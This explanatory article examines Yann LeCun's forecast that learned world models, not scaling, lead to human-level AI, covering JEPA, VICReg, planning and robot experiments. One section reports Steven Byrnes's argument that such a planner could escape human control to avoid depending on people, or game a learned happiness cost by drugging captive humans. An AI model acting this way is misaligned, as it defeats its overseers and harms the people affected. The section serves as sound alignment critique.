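# Yann LeCun's 2022 forecast that learned world models, not scale, lead to human-level AI

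## What LeCun forecast in February 2022

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. On February 23, 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he questioned at a company event and in a blog post whether more data and bigger models would lead to human-level AI. He proposed instead a machine that learns an internal model of how the world works, mostly by watching it, and plans with that model. He has held this view since. In November 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build such models (Fortune, 2026).

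LeCun used "human-level AI" to mean a machine that learns, reasons and plans about as well as a person. He prefers the phrase to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the more common name for the goal, because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. He gave no test for human-level AI, so parts of the forecast are hard to score.

### Why scale looked promising

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Predicting the next piece of text is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden parts of its input from the visible parts. The original text already contains the missing words, as TechTalks' *Meta’s Yann LeCun on his vision for human-level AI* (2022) explained, so nobody has to label the data, and the training set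 can include Wikipedia, news sites and many other sources.

LeCun had advocated self-supervised learning for years, but he expected it to succeed with video rather than text. He had spent at least a decade working on video prediction, hoping that a system that learned to predict what happens next would also learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he said he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. LeCun and the people he disagreed with all thought that prediction is a good way to learn, but they differed over what a machine should predict and how far the existing approach could go.

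The main evidence for that recipe was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the important change was qualitative. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, though nobody had designed it to do so.

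Size also paid off at a predictable rate. Earlier in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had measured how a language model's prediction error, its "loss", falls with scaling, that is, as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computation that goes into training. The error followed a power law. In the form that Gwern used,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day). Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 took 3,640 units, which gives a loss of about 1.73, roughly half of Gwern's estimate for GPT-2. A thousand times more computation would bring it to about 1.24. The formula gives no hint of what a model with that loss could do. Gwern admitted to having no idea, and to knowing of nobody who had.

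Gwern argued that a falling error adds up to intelligence because the easy gains come first. A model learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together, then grammar, and each step removes less error than the one before. The mistakes that remain, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt, take knowledge of the world to avoid. People predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character. To match them, a model would have to handle causation and common sense, because the text that people write depends on both. Gwern had long been unable to fault this argument but remained unconvinced, because the necessary text might not exist or the architecture might stall on surface patterns. GPT-3 removed much of that doubt.

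Gwern distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get more sophisticated behavior simply by training larger networks. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to the AI lab DeepMind, the parts of an intelligent machine must also be very large, but researchers still have to invent them piece by piece. LeCun's position is closer to the weak version than to a rejection of scale.

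The bluntest statement of the strong view came in May 2022, three months after LeCun's event. DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single model that could write text, play video games and control a robot arm, and a columnist at The Next Web had dismissed it as a bundle of narrow skills. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was more careful in the rest of the thread, where he listed scaling problems that still needed research, including efficiency, faster sampling, smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nonetheless attacked the view as "scaling-über-alles", which he defined as the idea that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental innovation. De Freitas's list makes the disagreement harder to pin down, because he could count a better memory as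 a scaling improvement while LeCun could count it as a new concept.

### The event and the blog post

The official theme of Meta's "Inside the Lab" event was AI for the metaverse, the virtual worlds the company was then building (Meta AI, *Inside the Lab*, 2022). LeCun's part included a conversation with Bengio and the podcaster Lex Fridman about the path to human-level intelligence. Meta AI's companion post, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), gives the fuller account of his ideas.

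LeCun's argument starts with driving. A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours. The best autonomous systems of the time needed millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of trials in simulators, and still drove less reliably than a person. On stage, LeCun put the teenager's practice at 15 to 20 hours. Analytics India Magazine's *Bengio & LeCun debate on how to crack human-level AI* recorded his explanation that a person already knows what happens to a car that goes off a cliff, while a machine without that knowledge has to drive off the cliff, perhaps several thousand times, before it stops doing so.

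The example is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. The teenager brings well over a decade of experience to the first lesson, and LeCun himself argues that this background knowledge mostly explains how quickly the teenager learns. An advocate of scale can accept that and reply that a large pretrained model supplies the background knowledge. Gwern suggested nearly this in 2020, writing that models like GPT-3 could be plugged into other systems to give them an understanding of the world. The comparison was also with driving systems that learned from labels and trial and error, and Meta AI's post does not mention language models.

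In the post, Meta AI asked, "Is it simply a matter of more data and bigger AI models?" It did not give a definite answer, but introduced LeCun's "alternate vision", in which the ability to learn world models "may be the key". A world model, as used here, estimates the state of the world and predicts how it will change, including in response to actions. LeCun later described it to Manyika as taking the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicting the state at time t + 1. The post describes common sense as a collection of such models that an animal or a person uses to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. With these models, a new driver who has never seen a snowy road can still expect it to be slippery.

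Meta AI acknowledged that the idea was decades old in psychology, control engineering and robotics. LeCun proposed that machines should learn their world models by self-supervised learning, largely from observation. He sketched a design of six modules around a predictor he called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture).

Meta AI's post is frequently hedged. According to the post, it "could be argued" that training world models is the main challenge for AI over "the next decades", and the "hope" was that the proposed predictor could learn how the world works from video. Meta AI listed several parts of the design that nobody had yet worked out, including how to train the module that coordinates the others, and called the effort long-term, with "no guarantees of success". The post reads as a research agenda that includes a forecast, and anyone who treats it as a confident prediction is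 reading later statements into it.

LeCun was firmer when he spoke for himself. On 17 May 2022 he responded to the debate over Gato with a numbered list, which Choe (2022) reproduced in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*. He wrote that scaling up is "necessary but not sufficient" because fundamental concepts are still missing. Some of these might be close, he wrote, but nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* contrasted this view with de Freitas's claim that the game was over. After his position paper appeared that June, LeCun also called his peers' work on large language models "necessary but not sufficient" when he spoke to ZDNET (*Meta's AI guru LeCun*). By May 2025 his tone had hardened. In an interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said of human-level AI from "just scaling up LLMs" that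 it "is just not going to happen".

### Three claims

These statements contain three separate claims, and evidence can support one of them while undermining another.

The first claim is that scaling existing models will not be enough. Because it covers all future scaling, no set of results can prove it. Diminishing returns from scaling would support it, as would a record of large advances that each needed something besides more size, data and computation. A machine that reached human level by the same route as GPT-3 would refute it. Impressive new models are only partial evidence against it, because LeCun agreed that scale was necessary and so expected bigger models to be better. Better evidence would be whether language models acquire the abilities he tied to the missing concepts, especially reasoning and planning.

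Even that test depends on what counts as scaling and what counts as a new idea. LeCun told Manyika that systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system reached human level, de Freitas could credit scaling, and LeCun could still say that scaling alone had failed. If the first claim held up, it would be little evidence for world models in particular, because Marcus made the same claim. Bengio also said at the Meta event that human-level AI was still far off, but he looked to conscious processing in the brain for what was missing.

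The second claim is that learned world models are what AI still needs to reach human level. It would gain support if machines with such models learned new physical skills in hours, as the teenager does, while otherwise similar machines without them did not. It would lose support if systems that nobody had trained to model the world reached human level anyway, or if good world models turned out to add little. The evidence would be mixed if, as Gwern's argument predicts, a language model learned about causation and object permanence because it could not predict text well without them. LeCun would then be right that intelligence needs a world model but wrong that scaling cannot supply one. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to test whether language models can predict the results of actions in situations that their training text does not describe.

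The third claim is that the modular, JEPA-based design is a good way to get world models. This is the most specific of the three and the easiest to test. A JEPA predicts a representation of a missing or future input, whereas a generative model produces the words or pixels themselves. The representation is a list of numbers that keeps some details of the input and drops others. Experimenters can train both kinds of model on similar data, with similar computation, and see which predicts and plans better. If JEPAs do better and the other modules can be made to work with them, the claim holds. If video generators make equally good simulators, the claim is doubtful, but the general case for world models would still hold.

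LeCun attached no date, measure or stake to any of this. TechTalks loosely described him in March 2022 as "betting on" self-supervised learning, but nobody took the other side and he stood to lose nothing definite. The phrase "the next decades" is compatible with almost any situation in 2026. In July 2022, on a podcast page from Meta, he described getting machines to learn more like people and animals as the big challenge of the next decade. That horizon is shorter, but he was still describing a research problem rather than an event that anyone could check.

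### The dates he added later

LeCun became more specific at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2025. According to the transcript, *Debating Technology*, he gave the language-model paradigm a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models anymore. The next words are garbled, but they appear to limit the claim to use as "the central component of any AI system". Later in the session he dropped this limit and said that LLMs were "not going to be with us five years from now".

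The three-to-five-year window, counted from January 2025, runs from January 2028 to January 2030. As of December 2026, its start is still more than a year away. The forecast fails on the more charitable reading if language models are still the central component of leading AI systems in January 2030, and on the literal reading of his later remark if people are still using them at all. Hybrids would be a problem for either reading, since a system could keep a language model but use a different component for planning.

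He was less consistent about what would come next. At the start of the session he said that a new paradigm would emerge within three to five years. When an audience member asked where the field would be in five years, he said that systems with some common sense would exist by then if his group's plan succeeded on the timetable they hoped for. He attached no such condition to his prediction that language models would decline, so one prediction could prove right and the other wrong.

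LeCun made two other statements in that session that are easier to check. He named understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning as four essentials of intelligent behavior, and said that LLMs were capable of none of them. He also said that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, although some people were predicting that it would. That period ends in January 2027.

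In support, LeCun offered a calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of about three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes per second the optic nerves have carried about the same amount. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own, because raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision closely resembles the next, while people have already compressed a great deal into writing. Even if the argument holds, it applies only to training on text. It doesn't show that a scaled-up model could not learn from video, so LeCun also needs his separate argument that predicting pixels is intractable.

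He has made the same argument since. In Seoul in October 2026 he again contrasted teenagers who learn to drive with the absence of fully self-driving cars, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he considers the sequences predictable. In April 2026 he told Brown University (2026) that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path toward human intelligence, without having reached it. That puts human-level AI no earlier than about April 2031, more than a year after the date by which he expects language models to be replaced.

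## The proposed design and how it is meant to work

On June 27, 2022, LeCun posted the full design for comment on the peer-review website OpenReview, in a position paper titled *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He added the mathematics behind JEPA, a step-by-step planning procedure and a way of turning planned actions into habits to Meta AI's February outline. He also explained how planning could cope with an uncertain future, and listed the parts he did not know how to build. By his own account, almost all the ideas were old, and the paper's purpose was to combine them.

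### The six modules

Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts where a series of actions would lead. The actor proposes those actions and sends its choice to the motors. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states together with their costs. LeCun suggested updating only part of this memory at a time, because most actions change very little of the world. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms need to change.

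The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task. LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals have a single world-model "engine" that they reconfigure for each situation, rather than a separate model for every skill. Knowledge from one task would then be available for others. The drawback is that the machine could work on only one complex task at a time, which LeCun believes is also true of people.

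The cost module measures how bad a state is, as a single number. LeCun describes it as the machine's discomfort. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers set and the machine cannot change. For a robot, it might include damage, overheating and a low battery, as well as social terms such as discomfort at human pain. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. To train it, the machine retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction. A good critic predicts trouble early, so the machine doesn't have to simulate as far ahead. IC and TC are each a weighted sum of smaller terms, and the configurator can change the weights to focus the machine on different goals.

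LeCun wanted all these modules to be differentiable. A computer can then calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted states and, through them, the cost. The actor can use this calculation to improve a plan without trying it in the real world.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a legged robot stands at position 0 on a line, with a hot plate at position 2 and its charger at position 3. The world model computes the next position by adding the length of the step to the current position. The intrinsic cost is 5 on the hot plate and 0 elsewhere. The critic has learned that the battery runs low when the charger is far away, so it adds 1 for each unit of distance from the charger. The actor proposes two plans.

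| Plan | Predicted positions | Cost at each position | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, then step 1 | 2, then 3 | 6 (5 for heat, 1 for distance), then 0 | 6 |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 1, then 3 | 2 (distance only), then 0 | 2 |

The robot picks the plan with a cost of 2, but carries out only its first step. The floor is slippery, and the perception module now estimates that the robot is at 1.5 instead of 1. The rest of the old plan would take it to 3.5, past the charger, at a cost of 0.5. The robot therefore plans again from 1.5, finds that a step of 1.5 has a cost of 0, and takes it. It also stores the states and their costs, which it can later use to train the critic.

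Engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun dates the basic method to the 1950s. In his version, the machine learns the world model and the critic instead of relying on equations that an engineer wrote. The method also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine finds out how good an action is by trying it. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in their lecture notes on the design, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, that a machine with a known, differentiable cost can evaluate an action without taking it.

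The hot plate's cost jumps from 0 to 5 at a single point, so a gradient calculated anywhere else contains no information about the jump. LeCun accepts that in such cases the actor would have to use other methods, such as searching a tree of possible actions. These methods can be slow when there are many actions.

Planning every movement like this would be slow, so LeCun's design includes a faster mode. After the machine has planned its actions for a task, it trains a separate network, called the policy, to produce the same actions directly from the current state, much as a learner driver eventually stops having to think about every turn of the wheel. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and deliberate "System 2".

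### How JEPA makes predictions

The robot's world model could be a simple sum because one number described its whole world. LeCun proposed JEPA for a machine that sees video. Let x be a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, and y a clip of the same car a few seconds later. One encoder turns x into a representation, s_x, and another turns y into s_y. The representations could record the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees beside the road. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x.

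Nothing in x reveals which way the car will turn. The predictor therefore has a second input, the latent variable z, which stands for information about y that x does not contain. Here z = 0 could mean left and z = 1 right. The energy is the error of the prediction:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between two representations. To judge whether y is a plausible continuation of x, the machine finds the value of z that gives the lowest energy:

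F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

Suppose s_y is just the car's sideways position, with −1 for the left branch and +1 for the right, and D is the squared difference. If the car ends up at −0.9, the energy is 0.01 for z = 0 and 3.61 for z = 1. F is the lower value, 0.01, and the machine infers that the car turned left. For a car at +0.9, F is also 0.01, with z = 1. A car at 0, on the grass between the branches, has an energy of 1 for either z, so the model treats that outcome as implausible.

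Without z, the predictor would have to make a single guess. If half the cars go left and half go right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is the grass halfway between them. Dawid and LeCun explain blurry image predictions the same way, saying that a model that can make only one prediction learns the average of all the possibilities. Language models avoid the problem by giving a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible video frame. Energies are easier to work with because they don't have to add up to 1. They only have to be lower for plausible outcomes than for implausible ones. But they have no common scale, so the energies of two separately trained models are hard to combine.

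When the machine plans, y has not happened yet, so it has to try several values of z and predict the outcome of each. The number of possible futures grows quickly. A car that meets ten forks in a row has 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes, and the machine must discard most of them early.

### Why LeCun would not predict pixels

LeCun's main argument for JEPA is that most of what is in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. No model can predict exactly how the leaves on a tree will move or where the ripples on a pond will be, and a driver doesn't need to know. A generative model has to produce these details anyway. JEPA's encoder can drop them, and the latent variable z can account for the uncertainty that matters.

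This argument shows that nobody can predict every pixel correctly, but a generative model does not have to. It can use its own latent variable to produce one plausible set of ripples, which a planner can ignore. LeCun objects that the model must still represent the ripples, which leaves less capacity for more useful things. Experiments are needed to show how much that matters in practice.

JEPA also has a weakness, because some details that are hard to predict are important. For example, it is hard to predict what a pedestrian at the curb will do, but it matters to a driver. LeCun acknowledged that the structure of the encoders and predictor would implicitly determine what the representation keeps. He suggested training the system to predict additional quantities known to matter for the task. That should help, but someone has to choose those quantities, and self-supervised learning was attractive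 partly because it needed little human guidance.

### Collapse and how VICReg prevents it

If developers train a JEPA only to reduce its prediction error, training can produce a useless solution, called collapse. For example, both encoders and the predictor could output 0 for every clip. The error would then be zero for every pair of clips, even one in which the car turns into a cow. This can happen because the JEPA's target is the output of an encoder, which training also changes. A model that makes a single prediction of the pixels cannot fail like this, because its target is the real video, which training cannot alter.

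The latent variable allows another kind of collapse. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can ignore x and copy z. For any outcome, some value of z will then give a perfect fit. LeCun proposes limiting the information in z, for example by allowing it only a few values or by adding noise to it.

An older way to keep the encoders from collapsing is to show the model mismatched pairs of clips and train it to give them high energy. LeCun rejected these "contrastive" methods for the long run because, in the worst case, the number of mismatched examples grows exponentially with the size of the representation. He preferred to require that each representation carry a lot of information about its input. One method for this is VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, had introduced the year before. It adds up three penalties over a batch of examples:

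- Invariance is the average squared distance between the two representations of each pair. In a JEPA, the prediction error takes this role.
- Variance is the average over components of max(0, 1 − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a component across the batch. It penalizes any component that hardly changes from one example to the next.
- Covariance is the sum of the squared covariances between different components, divided by the number of components. It penalizes components that repeat one another.

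This example uses four clips, each represented by two numbers, and assumes that the two encoders always agree, so the invariance penalty is zero. The penalties below are for one encoder and leave out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable.

| Representations of the four clips | Invariance | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
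| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows a complete collapse, which triggers the variance penalty. In the middle row the numbers vary, but the second always equals the first, so the encoder can only sort the clips into two groups. The covariance penalty applies here. In the bottom row each clip has its own representation and there is no penalty. In practice, VICReg first passes the representations through another network, the expander, and applies the variance and covariance penalties to its larger output.

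These penalties only approximate the amount of information in a representation. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero has zero covariance with its square, even though it determines the square. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) also pushes representations toward a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution in an attempt to make them more informative. But an informative representation may not be useful. A television channel's logo in the corner of each clip differs between channels and is very easy to predict, so an encoder could satisfy VICReg partly by recording logos, which would not help a driver.

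### Planning through subgoals

A driver who knows how the wheel and pedals will move can predict the car's path over the next few seconds quite precisely. Over half an hour, traffic lights and other cars make the exact path unpredictable, but the driver can still say roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun concluded that a machine needs several levels of prediction. In a hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA), one JEPA makes short-term predictions from detailed representations. A second takes those representations as input, drops more of the detail, and predicts further ahead.

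Planning starts at the top level. For a commute, the upper level might find that being at the station by 8:30 and on the train by 8:40 leads to a low final cost. These "actions" are conditions for the lower level to meet. The lower level's cost measures how far its predicted state is from each condition, and it searches for movements that reduce that cost. In the robot example, reaching the charger could be a subgoal from a higher level, perhaps as part of a plan to carry a parcel across town.

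The upper level's plan can also include an impossible goal, such as reaching the station in five minutes when the car won't start. LeCun therefore thought it would be better to adjust the plans at all levels together than to work strictly from the top down. Earlier hierarchical planners mostly needed people to define the intermediate actions in advance. LeCun wanted the machine to learn them, and described hierarchical planning as a largely unsolved problem.

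### The parts LeCun could not specify

By June LeCun had a training method for the critic and a rough design for the memory, two of the parts that the February post had left open. He still called the memory's function "somewhat fuzzy", and he called the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. The configurator is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he left how it could learn to do so for future research.

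LeCun also did not know whether anyone could train an H-JEPA from video, or which way of limiting z would work best. He left open how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it has to learn by acting, which matters because the proposal relies heavily on observation. In the paper's defense, he told ZDNET that it was a "working document", and he compared it to explaining the principles of a rocket without the details.

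That is a reasonable defense of a research agenda, but it weakens the paper as support for a forecast. Deciding what to do next is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and the design assigns this to the module LeCun understood least. Researchers could build an excellent JEPA and still be far from the machine he described.

### Schmidhuber's claim of priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who worked on neural world models in the early 1990s, says that JEPA is not new. In a 2026 text, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, he compares it to Predictability Maximization (PMAX), a family of methods he published with his student Daniel Prelinger. In the simplest version, one network encodes an input, and a second network learns to predict that code from a different but related input. The first network is trained to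 make its code easier to predict while keeping enough information about its own input to prevent collapse. Schmidhuber adds that PMAX beat a generative method on a stereo vision task.

LeCun jokingly wrote back that he had invented everything, because in high school he had written down f(x) = 0 and every theory is a special case of that equation. He had made the same point seriously to ZDNET in 2022, when he dismissed Schmidhuber's claims as "flag-planting".

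PMAX, as Schmidhuber describes it, shares JEPA's central idea, which is to predict a learned representation while forcing it to stay informative. This similarity doesn't show that PMAX contained the rest of LeCun's design, such as the hierarchy and the planning. LeCun is inconsistent about credit in the paper. He wrote at the start that he "does not claim priority" for any of the ideas, but later listed a family of non-contrastive training methods among the paper's "main original contributions". Who deserves credit matters for the history of the field, but has little bearing on whether the design will work.

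### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the design would probably be dangerous if it worked. He criticized the intrinsic cost, which determines what the machine tries to achieve. LeCun had suggested that it could include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argued that any of these would give a capable planner a reason to escape human control. For example, if people might not recharge the machine, it can lower its expected hunger by making sure it never needs to ask them. He thought removing the three drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and many other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give a machine reasons to seek power.

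LeCun suggested adding social drives, such as pleasure at human joy, as a safeguard. He gave no method, so Byrnes proposed one. People would rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain, and a network trained on the ratings would become a fixed part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes pointed out that a machine could score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it.

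This example illustrates a general problem with planning by minimizing a learned cost. The rating network and the critic will both make mistakes in situations unlike their training examples. The actor searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it will tend to find bad plans that look good because of these mistakes. LeCun proposed fixing the intrinsic cost in advance, which prevents it from drifting but does not correct a poorly chosen cost.

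One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the rating network's mistakes, but said that people would then have to label states they could not interpret. He also asked how a fixed module could keep working as the world model learned and its representations changed. The commenter suggested making the world model learn very slowly and training other networks to translate its states into text. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposed further changes to the architecture.

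LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called the architecture "steerable and safe" because objectives drive its behavior. In an earlier article he co-wrote for Scientific American, he argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate. Neither point answers Byrnes's objection that nobody knows how to write objectives that would make the machine's behavior safe. Byrnes agrees that objectives would drive its behavior, and he assumes only that power would help the machine reduce its costs, not that it would want power for its own sake.

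## Experiments with the world models he proposed

LeCun's position paper contained no experiments. Meta's researchers began by testing the design's encoder and predictor. I-JEPA (2023) learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA (2024) extended the method to hidden parts of a video. Neither model took actions as input, so neither could plan.

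### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a model built by a team that included LeCun. The team first trained an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict the representations of those parts from the rest. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a second encoder, whose weights were a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights.

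The team then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely operated robot arm. This was less than 0.01% of the amount of video used to train the encoder. The recordings included failures, and the team used no labels for the task or its outcome. The predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from recent frames, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

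The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans toward a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a proposed movement a is

E(a) = |P(a) − z_goal|

where P(a) is the predicted representation after the movement and z_goal is the representation of the photograph. The planner samples 800 movements at random, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, and samples again around those. After ten rounds the arm makes the movement that the search has settled on, and the process starts again from a new camera frame. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

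The team tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that copies demonstrated actions instead of predicting their results. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Meta's team trained it further on the full collection that their 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
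|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results support LeCun's idea that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching, and then needs only a little experience of acting. The arm picked up and placed the box in 65% of pick-and-place trials but grasped it in only 25% of grasping trials, even though it can't place a box without grasping it. The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the gap. The arm also had more help in the pick-and-place trials. People supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and the planner worked toward them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. In LeCun's design, the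 machine would find such subgoals itself.

Assran and colleagues list other limits. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The predictor must also infer from the image which way the arm will move, and it makes mistakes when the camera does not show the robot's base. The team moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

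V-JEPA 2 also benefited from scaling. With ten times as many videos, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution, its average accuracy on six image and video classification tasks rose by 4 points, to 88.2%. This is consistent with LeCun's view that scale is necessary.

The comparison with Octo cannot show whether predicting representations made the difference, because the two systems differ in almost every respect. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports a more controlled test, which trained an identical small predictor on top of each of several frozen video encoders and used it to plan in a simulated robot environment. On clean images, planning nearly always succeeded with the V-JEPA encoders but failed in most episodes with VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, and with VideoPrism, which learns by contrastive methods. When parts of the images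 were degraded or covered, the planner completed 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's choice of training objective. But the encoders came from separate projects with different training data, so the objective may not account for the whole difference. The test also leaves out full video generators, which predict the future frames themselves.

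### Simpler training: LeJEPA, LeWorldModel and LeWAM

V-JEPA 2's protection against collapse works in practice, but it needs careful tuning and there is little theory to explain why it works. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces it with a single penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions, which gives one number per example in each direction, and measures how far those numbers depart from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder gets a large penalty because its numbers in any given direction are all the same. SIGReg can also detect when one component is the square of another, because a square is never negative, while half of a bell curve centered on zero is. VICReg's covariance penalty can miss this relationship.

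The weight of the penalty is the only important setting developers have to tune. An encoder trained this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, reached 79% accuracy when the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used the same penalty to train a world model that takes actions as input. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, using recorded images and actions without rewards. It encodes each frame as 192 numbers. Computing a full plan takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen encoder trained on about 124 million images.

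LeCun and many of the same researchers later built a shared test platform. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reported these success rates on it. In Push-T the machine pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube a simulated arm moves a cube.

| Method | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a seven-part training objective | 78% | 62% |
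| GCBC, which copies recorded actions | 75% | 84% |

LeWorldModel beat the earlier JEPA on both tasks with much simpler training, but on Cube it did worse than GCBC, which has no world model. It also did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM in the simplest environment tested, where an agent moves between two rooms. LeWorldModel's developers suspect that SIGReg is a poor fit there because it spreads variation across 192 numbers, while very little in the scene varies.

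*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) added a learned policy. LeCun's design trains the policy after the machine has planned, whereas LeWAM trains it together with the encoder and world model. The policy proposes several plans, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner adjusts the actions by gradient descent to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. LeCun had asked for differentiable modules so that they could be used this way.

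In its main results, LeWAM raised success rates from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-rich tasks, in which a robot has to handle objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long-horizon tasks. The abstract describes the contact-rich baseline only as "prior JEPAs". The long-horizon baseline is LeWorldModel with a random-search planner, and the long-horizon figures are averages over four tasks whose goals lie 100 steps ahead. Over all ten simulated tasks, LeWAM averaged 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for the same version of LeWorldModel.

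| Task | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Cube | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window and buttons) | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Puzzle (a grid of buttons) | 0.7% | 3.3% |

A hundred steps is about ten seconds in Push-T and five seconds in the other tasks, so these horizons are long only compared with those of earlier models.

The policy also accounts for much of the success rate. On the same four tasks with goals 25 steps ahead, the policy alone succeeded in 86.7% of episodes, and planning with the world model raised that to 91.5%. When the researchers removed the policy and used random search, LeWAM's world model did better than LeWorldModel on Cube (86.0% against 63.8%) but worse on Push-T (84.0% against 92.4%).

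On physical robots, Fu and colleagues ran LeWAM's policy without planning. Across three tasks, it succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an imitation method with no world model, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger vision-language-action model. LeWAM is therefore competitive on real hardware, but these trials do not show that a world model helps there.

### A theorem, and models that break when the background changes

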